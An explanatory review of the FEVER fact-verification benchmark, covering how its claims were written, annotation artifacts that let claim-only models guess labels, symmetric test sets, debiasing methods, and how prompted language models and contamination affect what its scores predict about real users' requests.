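# How well FEVER-style benchmarks predict the way AI models handle real users' requests

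## What FEVER is and what its scores are meant to show

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is a dataset of 185,445 short factual statements about things that have a Wikipedia page. Researchers at the University of Sheffield and Amazon published it in 2018 so that others could build and compare programs that check statements against written sources. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) called it the most popular and best-studied dataset for that task.

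FEVER tests claim verification, the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. Most programs that do this search a collection of documents for relevant pages, pick out the relevant sentences, and then judge the claim against them. The search is hard because a claim often lacks the words that would lead to the evidence against it. For example, the sentence that refutes "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

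Every claim in FEVER is constructed, meaning that somebody wrote it for the dataset. Natural claims are those that people made or doubted in ordinary life, whether in speech, posts, articles or users' questions. A FEVER score measures performance on constructed claims. Whether it also predicts how an AI model will treat natural ones depends a good deal on how the dataset was made.

### How annotators wrote the claims

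To build FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They took 5,000 of these pages from a list of the most visited, and the rest from pages that those 5,000 linked to. Fifty trained annotators, all native speakers of US English, wrote and labelled the claims. Each writer received a randomly chosen sentence and used it to write claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject.

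FEVER's claim writers were given a source sentence and a "dictionary" containing the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. The dictionary was a compromise, because claims that only reworded the source sentence would have been trivial to check, and claims that drew freely on the writers' own knowledge might have had no answer in Wikipedia.

In one FEVER example, the source sentence lists the countries that share a land border with India, including China. The dictionary entry for China describes it as the world's most populous country. An annotator combined the two to write the claim that one of India's land borders is with the world's most populous country.

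A different annotator then labeled the claim, knowing which page it concerned but not which sentence it came from. The annotator could see the introductions of that page and the pages it linked to, and could add any other Wikipedia page. Neither sentence is enough alone to support the India claim, so the annotator has to select the one about India's borders, attach the one about China's population, and mark the pair as supporting the claim. (Thorne and colleagues print this claim without its recorded label, but under their guidelines the two sentences make it "supported".) A program taking the test gets only the claim and has to find both sentences among more than five million articles.

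Writers also altered their claims in six ways. At this stage they could use their own knowledge and invent falsehoods. Each example below alters the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK. The last column shows what the original claim, if true, implies about the new one.

| Alteration | New claim | If the original is true |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | True |
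| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before | False |
| Substitution of something similar | Barack Obama visited France | Open |
| Substitution of something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Open |
| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | Open |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | True (as of 2017) |

The finished claims average 9.4 tokens, or roughly nine words. Thorne and colleagues kept them tidy by barring pronouns and cautious phrases such as "it is reported that". The annotators later agreed to flag claims containing words like "many" or "famous", as well as claims about deaths, large recent disasters, or controversial religious or social matters. The researchers left out the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous.

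### What the labels mean

Each claim is labeled supported, refuted, or "not enough information" (NEI), based on a single copy of Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

Annotators have to use judgement to decide whether a claim is refuted or NEI. Thorne and colleagues asked them to be cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer should not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since people can hold two citizenships. Yet Bekoulis and colleagues reproduce a FEVER claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books, which is labelled "refuted" based on a sentence saying that she appears in American ones. By the reasoning in the Shakira example, this claim looks more like NEI.

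To measure consistency, the researchers had five annotators label the same 7,506 claims and computed Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. FEVER's annotators scored 0.68, or about two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, they judged four labels wrong, although in other cases the annotators had selected too little evidence.

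NEI is the least reliable of the three labels. It is supposed to mean that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim, but annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each one. After a 2018 competition on the dataset, volunteers re-examined 618 claims that at least one competing system had got wrong. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 87 claims labelled NEI did have evidence for or against them. The sample favours difficult claims, so the proportion does not apply to the whole dataset, but a system could lose points for finding evidence that the annotator had missed.

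The researchers divided the claims so that no Wikipedia page supplied claims to more than one part:

| Part | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for the competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

Supported claims make up 55% of the training set, while the sets used for scoring contain equal numbers of all three labels. The researchers balanced them by randomly discarding claims from the larger classes. This makes scores easier to interpret, since blind guessing gets a third of the labels right. But there is no reason to expect a fact-checking tool to receive true, false and unresolvable claims in equal numbers.

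### Two scores, and what the difference between them means

Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. The FEVER score is stricter because, for a supported or refuted claim, the system must also return every sentence in at least one of the evidence sets that annotators marked. NEI claims need only the right label.

The first system that Thorne and colleagues built reached 50.91% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 31.87%. The 19-point gap means that nearly one in five test claims got the right label without a complete set of marked evidence. The two scores don't show why. Some of those answers may have rested on good evidence that annotators had overlooked, since the regular annotators found only 72% of the evidence that expert annotators found when searching without a suggested time limit. Others may have been lucky guesses or based only on the claim's wording.

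Because NEI answers require no evidence, a program that gives that answer to every claim gets 33.33% on the stricter score, slightly more than the first real system did.

Systems improved quickly. The winner of the 2018 competition reached 68.21% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 64.21%. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) reported 80.24% and 77.70% on the same hidden test claims, ahead of every other system at the time. The gap between the two measures had shrunk to under three points, so a correct label nearly always came with the evidence that annotators had marked. This is real progress at finding and citing Wikipedia sentences, but it does not prove that the system needed those sentences to choose the label.

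### What its makers wanted from it

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER because training machine learning systems required more checked claims, with evidence attached, than earlier datasets provided. Two of those datasets held 106 and 300 claims, and a third held 12,800 but gave no justification that a program could use. The team hoped FEVER would stimulate research on verifying claims against text, and expected systems developed on it to work on other textual sources too.

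Amazon also had a product in mind. Arpit Mittal, a co-author who worked on the company's Alexa assistant, wrote in a post on the Sheffield website that the dataset could help build systems that can answer any question with verifiable information (Mittal, in *Amazon and University of Sheffield Researchers Make Large-Scale Fact Extraction and Verification*).

Neither account mentions an aim of matching what the public wants checked. The part of the design closest to public demand is the list of most visited pages, which reflects what people look up but is weak evidence of what they doubt. *What do people want to fact-check?* (Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that designers built benchmarks of this kind for training and evaluation, not to mirror demand. Problems start when someone uses the score to predict how a system will behave in use.

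### Three ways a score can mislead

If a model does well on FEVER but badly with the public, it may have used a shortcut to guess FEVER's labels, or it may be facing a different mix of claims or a different task. These problems are separate and need separate evidence. Removing every shortcut from a dataset doesn't change its mix of topics, and a dataset with a realistic mix could still include evidence that no user would supply.

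The way people make a dataset can leave patterns that reveal the label. These patterns, called annotation artifacts, let a model take shortcuts. This risk appeared early in FEVER, when most annotators in trials struggled to write negations that did more than insert "not". The standard test for artifacts is a claim-only classifier, a model that predicts the label from the claim without seeing the evidence. With three balanced labels, it should get about a third right. A score well above that means the wording carries information about the label, so a model trained on the dataset can score higher than it would on claims written differently.

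A distribution gap is a difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix in use. Ghafouri and colleagues found one between FEVER and the statements people submitted to a fact-checking tool. Such a gap can change a model's score in two ways. The composition effect comes only from the proportions of each type of input. If a model is weaker on health claims than on film claims, a larger share of health claims will lower its average, even though it handles each type as well as before. The within-type effect occurs when inputs of the same type are harder or easier in use than in the test.

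The mix of questions alone can change a score substantially. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares machine-generated questions about a set of documents with questions that people wrote in a survey, many of them about class schedules and exam deadlines. A rule that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scores 0.233 on the generated questions and 0.545 on the human ones. The more realistic mix raised the score here, so a difference between benchmark questions and real ones does not necessarily inflate benchmark scores.

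The task may also differ, because people use a deployed system (the model together with its search tools, instructions and interface), while many experiments test the model alone and supply the evidence. The full FEVER task does require a search, and one of the first models did much worse when that step was included. It labelled 80.82% of development claims correctly when given the annotators' evidence, but only 52.09% when the system had to find its own.

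Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured the same thing with a current model. They tested it twice on 293 claims drawn from FEVER, from an adversarial sequel to FEVER, and from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model checked each claim once against a small store of annotated evidence and once against the full collections. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, depending on the dataset. Because the claims and the model stayed the same, shortcuts in the wording or a different mix of claims cannot explain the drop, though its size was measured on only one fairly small model.

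Even a full search can find counter-evidence only if someone has published it. To refute the FEVER claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, a system needs a sentence saying that it is a Spanish-language one. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) contrasts this claim with the rumour that half a million sharks could die for a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had published a statement that the sharks were safe, so fact-checkers traced the rumour to its false premise about an ingredient. Of 75 false or mostly false claims that the paper analysed, professionals had refuted only 20 with direct counter-evidence. In 49 cases they had relied on knowing where the claim came from. The claims all came from PolitiFact and Snopes, whose editors choose what to check, so the proportions may not hold for an ordinary user's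 questions.

FEVER also limits each exchange to one self-contained sentence and three possible answers. It has no label for sources that disagree, although Thorne and colleagues found Wikipedia pages ranking Pakistan's economy both 41st and 42nd in the world. AVeriTeC adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. FEVER's answers also don't change with the date. India has since overtaken China in population, so the claim about India's most populous neighbour is now false, but a chatbot that correctly told a user so would be marked wrong.

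## Audits and altered test pairs: labels that can be guessed without evidence

A program can label many FEVER claims correctly without being given any evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a claim-only classifier built on BERT, a language model whose pretraining data included Wikipedia. It labeled 61.7% of the claims in FEVER's development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label.

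NSMN, the leading system in the 2018 competition, got 69.7% right with evidence, only eight points more than the model that saw only the claim. But this comparison understates how much evidence helps, because the two models differ in design and a full system sometimes fails to find the evidence it needs. Thorne and Vlachos (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* by training RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with and without evidence. It scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% when it also received text from Wikipedia, so the claim alone gave it about half of its advantage over guessing.

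### Which words give the label away

To find the source of the problem, Schuster and colleagues counted how often each two-word phrase appeared with each label. Ranking phrases by percentage alone would favour rare ones, since a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has a perfect record. They used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which also takes account of how common the phrase is:

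LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The first term, p(w, l), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset in which w appears in a claim labeled l. Inside the logarithm, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in claims labeled l, and p(l) is how common l is overall. If the phrase is unrelated to the label, p(l | w) equals p(l) and LMI is zero.

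The phrase with the highest LMI for refuted claims is "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only 20.5% of all training claims are refuted. The ratio of these percentages is about 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478, and dividing that by 1.40 gives a p(w, l) of about 0.00106, which means that roughly one in every 950 two-word phrases in the training set is a "did not" in a refuted claim. "Yet to" is a more reliable sign, with 90% of its occurrences in refuted claims, but it is only about half as common, so its LMI is lower, at 0.000721.

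Most of the other top phrases for refuted claims are also negations, such as "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". This fits the fact that annotators often made false claims by negating true ones. The pattern also holds in the development set, where 90% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims.

Phrases are weaker signs of the other two labels. "At least one" suggests a supported claim, but claims containing "worked with", the top phrase for NEI, have that label only 40% of the time. Schuster and colleagues estimate that common phrases of this kind could reveal the labels of 34% of the refuted claims in the development set, 33% of the supported claims and 16% of the NEI claims.

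A claim-only model might also do well by using facts from its earlier training. BERT, for example, could have learned from Wikipedia that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish, and would then need no evidence to reject the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network. To separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of the claims' wording, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a simpler claim-only model, InferSent. One started with GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it in a large body of text. The other started with random numbers, which gave it no prior information about any word.

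The version with GloVe scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing remained without outside knowledge. The random version could not have memorized many useful facts during training either, since the development claims come from different Wikipedia pages. These results are good evidence that InferSent relies more on wording than on knowledge. They don't show how BERT gained its extra four points, which could come from more factual knowledge or from better detection of cues.

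### Turning one pair into four

A high claim-only score shows that cues exist, but a model that also has the evidence might not use them. To find out, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the cues are useless. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, wrote a new claim and new evidence that contradict the originals, and then combined the four sentences in every possible way:

| Claim | Evidence (paraphrased) | Label | Source |
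|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons | Refuted | FEVER |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Refuted | New claim, new evidence |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | His only team was the Giants | Supported | FEVER claim, new evidence |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons | Supported | New claim, FEVER evidence |

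"Did not" now appears in one refuted pair and one supported pair. The same is true of every other phrase in the set, so a model that uses only the claim will get exactly half of the pairs right. Schuster and colleagues called this the symmetric test set and made its 956 pairs from 239 FEVER originals. They left out NEI pairs because those are easy to generate.

Two people checked a random sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so poor labelling cannot explain much of what followed. All three models that Schuster and colleagues tested did far worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims:

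| Model | FEVER development claims | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM, an older sentence-comparison model | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

### How much of the fall comes from shortcuts

Schuster and colleagues suggest that the models' scores fell because the models had learned FEVER's cues. That is probably part of the reason, but how they built the test set also affects how far the scores fell.

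The 239 original pairs came from those that NSMN had already answered correctly. A model that looks only at the claim and gets the original pair right will give the same answer when the evidence changes, and that answer will now be wrong. It will also give the same answer to both pairs containing the new claim, so it will get one right and one wrong. Its score on the three new pairs is therefore 33%. The selection pushes the scores of cue-following models below the 50% that they would get on the full set. NSMN scored 58.7%, so it must have made some use of the evidence.

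The new evidence is a bigger complication because it is usually false. One invented sentence contradicts the fact that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, and another states that Aristotle, who spent time in Athens, never visited it. Two of the three new pairs in each group rely on a sentence like this. A model trained on Wikipedia may disregard such a sentence because it conflicts with what the model learned, which is a different problem from reacting to the words "did not".

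Schuster and colleagues wanted models to follow the evidence even when it conflicts with what they know, since facts change. Their example is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which stopped being true in July 2019. This is a reasonable goal for a fact-checking tool with a trustworthy source, but a user might be better off with a tool that hesitated over a page saying that Aristotle never went to Athens. A separate score for the new claims with real evidence would help separate the two problems, but the paper reports only one figure for all the new pairs.

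Later experiments show that the drop in accuracy also depends heavily on the model. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) trained two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on FEVER alone. The smaller model scored 95.1% on FEVER and 81.2% on symmetric pairs, and the larger one scored 96.5% and 87.1%. They lost only about 14 and 9 points, even though both had learned from the same claims, which contain cues to their labels.

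Even the same model can score quite differently in different studies. On a second version of the symmetric set, Thorne and Vlachos got 74.8% from an ordinary BERT, while Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) got 64.4% in *Mind the Trade-off*. The 23- to 28-point drop in the original experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how much shortcuts inflate FEVER scores in general.

### Training models to ignore the cues

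Writing a large symmetric training set would have been too expensive, so Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the existing training data by giving some claims more weight. If most claims containing "did not" are refuted, the few that aren't should count for more during training.

Each training claim i receives an extra weight αᵢ, which makes its total weight 1 + αᵢ. For a phrase j and a label c, the remaining bias is:

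b(j, c) = total weight of claims with phrase j and label c / total weight of all claims with phrase j

The method takes the largest of the three label shares for each phrase and adds these up over all phrases. It chooses the claim weights αᵢ that minimize this sum, with a penalty for extreme weights. The model then trains as usual, except that the error on claim i is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

Schuster and Shah (2019) reported in conference slides that, before re-weighting, 11% of the occurrences of "did not" were in supported claims, 83% in refuted claims and 6% in NEI claims. After re-weighting, the shares were 29%, 35% and 36%, so the phrase was barely informative about the label.

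The effect on the models was modest. BERT's score on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the original development claims, BERT's score fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, and ESIM's from 80.8% to 76.0%.

BERT's loss seems to have been mostly chance. The project's code repository, *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, gives averages over five training runs, in which BERT scored 85.9% on FEVER with or without re-weighting. Utama and colleagues also found almost no loss when they compared several methods on BERT:

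| Training method | FEVER development claims | Symmetric set, version 1 | Symmetric set, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Re-weighting | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

A product of experts combines the main model's predictions with those of a claim-only model during training, so that the main model learns mostly from claims whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues introduced, keeps all the claims but trains the model to make less confident predictions on those that a claim-only model easily labels correctly.

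These methods all require someone to know where the cues are. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, avoided this by replacing the claim-only model with a very small one, expecting a weak model to pick up the easiest patterns, whatever they are. This raised BERT's symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0%, but lowered its FEVER score from 85.6% to 82.0%. The best earlier symmetric score they list is 66.3%.

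Removing these cues from training barely changed BERT's score on FEVER's own test. The score should have dropped if BERT had depended heavily on them, which suggests that BERT could usually get the same answers from the evidence. Another possible explanation is that re-weighting two-word phrases left other, subtler cues in place.

Thorne and Vlachos got a much larger improvement by further training models on about 700 symmetric pairs. BERT's score on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its FEVER score fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. They recovered some of the loss with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parts of the model that mattered most for the original task. With it, BERT scored 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER.

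Thorne and Vlachos attribute the loss to the extra pairs having only two labels. That could also have inflated the gain, since a model can improve on these pairs just by learning never to answer NEI.

### Natural claims have cues too

It might seem that researchers could avoid all this by collecting claims that people really made. Thorne and Vlachos tested RoBERTa on two datasets of natural claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, both with and without the text that accompanies each claim:

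| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER without NEI | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Liar-Plus reduced to true and false | 72.6% | 70.5% |

On the natural claims, the model did slightly better without the accompanying text. Thorne and Vlachos point out that this text isn't really evidence, so it may have made the labels harder to predict. The result therefore doesn't mean that natural claims contain stronger cues than FEVER's. The percentages are also hard to compare across datasets, because each has its own set of labels and some labels are more common than others.

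But a model can learn something from natural claims alone. Thorne and Vlachos think the cues in these datasets reflect political viewpoints, whereas FEVER's come from mental shortcuts annotators took. For example, if fact-checkers rate most of the claims they check about a policy as false, a model can learn to reject claims about that policy without checking any of them.

The choice of claims can make labels easier to guess. Two thirds of the real-world claims that Pavlíček and colleagues sampled from AVeriTeC were refuted, so answering "refuted" every time would score 66%. An accuracy of 70% would be much less impressive on this sample than on FEVER's balanced test set.

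Some natural cues may also work outside the dataset. A topic that attracts many false rumours this year may attract more next year, but there is no reason to expect that people who say "did not" are usually wrong. A model that relies on natural cues might do reasonably well with the public for a while. It would still fail on the claims where checking matters most, such as a true statement that resembles a common rumour.

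### Keeping cues out from the start

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the successor to FEVER, shows that careful annotation can remove most of the claim-only advantage. It contains 87,026 constructed claims that a system must check against text and tables in Wikipedia. Aly, Guo and colleagues tracked which words were associated with which labels while annotators were still writing. They had noticed that people tend to write true claims when left to themselves, so they told writers whether the first of every three claims should be true or false.

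A claim-only BERT labelled 58% of FEVEROUS claims correctly, while always answering "supported" gets 56%. The margin is only two points, compared with 28 on FEVER. However, accuracy can miss weak cues when one label is so common. If a phrase raises the chance that a claim is refuted from 39% to 45%, "supported" may still be the best guess, in which case the cue wouldn't change the model's accuracy.

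Aly and colleagues did find that claims annotators had made by altering earlier ones were more often refuted, and that claims drawing on information beyond the given passage were more often supported. The dataset doesn't mark how each claim was made, although words like "which" and "who" are a faint clue. Given the claim-only result, these patterns probably don't help a model much.

Unlike FEVER's annotators, those for FEVEROUS also had to select evidence for NEI claims. Aly and colleagues reversed FEVER's rule about nationality, so a sentence calling Shakira Colombian now refutes the claim that she is Canadian. A model that learned FEVER's rule would lose points on such claims in FEVEROUS without being any worse at reading evidence.

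Aly and colleagues acknowledge that FEVEROUS still simplifies real claims a great deal. For instance, it has no cherry-picked claims, in which each fact is true but the overall impression is false.

### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built the VitaminC dataset from edits to Wikipedia. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are often nearly identical but support opposite claims. For example, one edit raised worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Toyota had sold more than 5 million is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one, so a model can't guess the label from the claim's wording alone.

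Human annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% contained a factual change. For each factual change, writers tried to produce one claim that only the old sentence supported and another that only the new one did. This gave 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. The team added another 163,180 by rewriting FEVER evidence in the same way as for the symmetric set.

The researchers then replaced the evidence for FEVER claims with a version that called for a different answer. A model that ignored the evidence would give the same answer both times. The smaller ALBERT model changed its answer 56% of the time when trained on FEVER alone, and 86% of the time when also trained on VitaminC.

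On FEVER itself, the same two versions scored 95.1% and 94.2%. Anyone choosing between them by FEVER score would have picked the one that responded less to changes in the evidence. This is a stronger reason not to rely on FEVER than the claim-only result, because it shows that models with almost the same score can use evidence very differently.

VitaminC also helps test whether false evidence caused the fall in scores on the symmetric set. If false evidence were the main difficulty, models should do worse on invented edits than on real ones. But the smaller ALBERT, when trained on FEVER alone, scored 79.2% on invented edits and 54.8% on real ones. The real edits may be harder for other reasons, though, since they include NEI pairs and often involve numbers.

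FEVER 2.0 tested complete systems with claims that people had designed to fool them. Under the competition rules in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), each attacking team had to submit a balanced set of claims. The organizers checked these by hand and reduced a team's score if many were ungrammatical or had the wrong label. They also added 1,000 claims of their own, using negation and other rewordings. According to *DeSePtion* (2020), the resulting dataset has 1,174 development claims and 1,180 test claims.

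Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) reported in *The FEVER2.0 Shared Task* that all but one of the newly submitted systems beat the previous year's winner on ordinary FEVER claims, but every system scored lower on the adversarial ones. The adversarial claims are useful for finding weaknesses, but the attackers chose them because systems got them wrong. The error rate on them is therefore weak evidence of how often a system would fail with ordinary users, who are mostly not trying to trick it.

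### Missing evidence as a giveaway

Most of this work concerns cues in the claims, but evidence can also reveal the label, especially for NEI. FEVER's annotators didn't select evidence for NEI claims, so anyone who trains a model on them has to supply a substitute. Thorne and Vlachos used random sentences from a related page. Other options are a blank marker or an unrelated passage, which a model could learn to recognize without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

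Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts. They trained models with a fixed marker as the evidence for every NEI claim. The models identified these cases perfectly, but when the researchers replaced the marker with a passage that was on topic but didn't settle the claim, the models never answered NEI. This happened with three models in all five training runs of each, and a smaller experiment on FEVER gave the same result.

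Qiu and colleagues chose the marker because it is an extreme case, but unrelated passages caused a similar problem. Models trained on them recognized only 22% of the difficult NEI cases in a small, human-checked set and labelled 57% of those cases "supported". In a deployed system, a search will usually return something on topic, so a system that makes this kind of mistake could confirm claims that its sources don't establish.

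Training on a mix of easy and difficult NEI cases raised the share that the model recognized to 92%, although the test had only 54 cases. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting NEI results separately for each kind of missing evidence.

### When language models write the test

Researchers increasingly use language models to write datasets, which is cheaper than hiring people, but the results may still contain words that give away the label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) studied this in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* using natural language inference, a task closely related to claim verification. In this task, a system reads one sentence and decides whether a second must be true, might be true or must be false.

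Researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that human writers had received for SNLI, a well-known dataset of labelled sentence pairs. They then trained BERT to predict the label from the second sentence alone. It was right for 72% of the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% of the machine-written ones. A much simpler classifier using only ten words labelled more than 60% of the machine-written examples correctly, while ten words barely helped on SNLI.

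The models tended to reuse the same ideas. When asked to contradict "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote that two women are swimming in a pool. It used "swimming" more than 16,000 times in the training data, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. By that count, about a third of all its contradictions mention swimming. Yet Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a hand-checked sample, so labels can be accurate and still be easy to guess.

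Some of the same cues appear in human-written sentences. A BERT model trained only on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than its score on SNLI. The three language models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak chose not to filter their output. Newer models or careful editing might leave fewer cues, but the results are a good reason to run a claim-only test on any machine-written benchmark.

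The result of a claim-only test depends on which claims the model is tested on. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that a claim-only model trained on machine-written scientific claims did little better than chance on SciFact, whereas one trained on SciFact's own claims did well. The machine-written claims may have contained no cues to the label, or the model may have learned cues that don't appear in SciFact's human-written claims. Proebsting and Poliak avoided this ambiguity by also testing each model on sentences from the same source as its training data.

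## Large language models tested on FEVER without training on it

Researchers now often test language models that haven't trained on FEVER by prompting them with instructions, a claim and usually some evidence, and asking for a label. These models have had little chance to learn that FEVER claims containing "did not" are usually refuted, so testing them this way should remove most of the problem with such cues. But a model that knows Wikipedia well may be able to label a claim without the evidence, and its answer can depend on the wording of the prompt.

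Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, prompted three small models with FEVER claims and evidence. One prompt contained only instructions, another added two labelled examples of each class, and a third told the model to think step by step:

| Model | Instructions only | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 66.6% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.4% | 61.3% | 72.1% |

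Gemma was the best of the three models with instructions alone and the worst with examples, so a single FEVER score isn't enough to rank them. The scores of larger and newer models may vary less with the prompt.

A BERT model that Mamta and Cocarascu trained on FEVER scored 94.0%, ten points above the best prompted result. Some of this lead may come from better reading of the evidence, but BERT also had more than 100,000 claims to learn FEVER's cues and labelling habits from. *SciClaims* (2025) likewise reports that trained models beat a prompted system by much more on FEVER than on SciFact or Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate. This difference could arise because training on FEVER teaches habits that are useful mainly on FEVER. Another possible reason is that SciFact has only 1,409 claims, which gives a model much less to learn from.

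### Answering from memory

Like BERT, a prompted model may have learned many of FEVER's facts from Wikipedia. Unlike cues in the wording of claims, this knowledge is useful to someone who asks about the same subject. But a score that depends on it poorly predicts how the model will handle a rumour that started after its training ended.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on several factual benchmarks, including a version of FEVER with only supported and refuted claims. The prompt contained 16 labelled examples but no evidence. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 81.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on similar claims without evidence, but only after training on FEVER. Sixteen examples can't teach a model many cues, so most of Llama's score probably came from facts it learned in earlier training.

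Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured how much evidence adds to memory. They tested five models on FEVEROUS, Climate-FEVER and HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. They didn't test FEVER itself. The models had to choose between "supported" and "refuted":

| Dataset | No evidence | With annotated evidence |
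|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| Climate-FEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

The FEVEROUS sample contains equal numbers of each label, so the models scored 11 to 14 points above guessing when they answered from memory. Giving them evidence added another 14 to 20 points. Bernardelle and colleagues describe every result without evidence as better than chance, but this is misleading for Climate-FEVER. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 72% of its claims have the same label, so always giving that label would match the weakest model.

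Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on FEVEROUS without evidence, well below the 81.5% that a closely related model scored on FEVER. The prompts differed, but FEVER's short, single-fact claims are probably easier to judge from memory.

Memory seems to help less with natural claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled 53.2% of AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence, while a system that combined a much smaller model with web search scored 76.4%. If the mix of labels resembled that in Pavlíček and colleagues' sample, always answering "refuted" would have beaten GPT-4o. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored between 80 and 99.5 out of 100 on four sets of rule-generated claims, and 76.7 on AVeriTeC. These scores are only roughly comparable because the datasets differ in more than how the claims were made.

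### Test claims in the training data

A model may also have seen FEVER's claims together with their labels, which researchers call contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats contamination as one form of leakage, a broader term that also covers training on a benchmark's source text, such as Wikipedia. The difference matters for FEVER because knowing Wikipedia can help a model answer users' requests, whereas remembering a test claim's label mostly helps it on the test.

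Contamination is hard to rule out because developers of the leading models keep their training data secret. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) therefore argued that researchers should measure contamination separately for each benchmark. The paper also noted that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on parts of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks.

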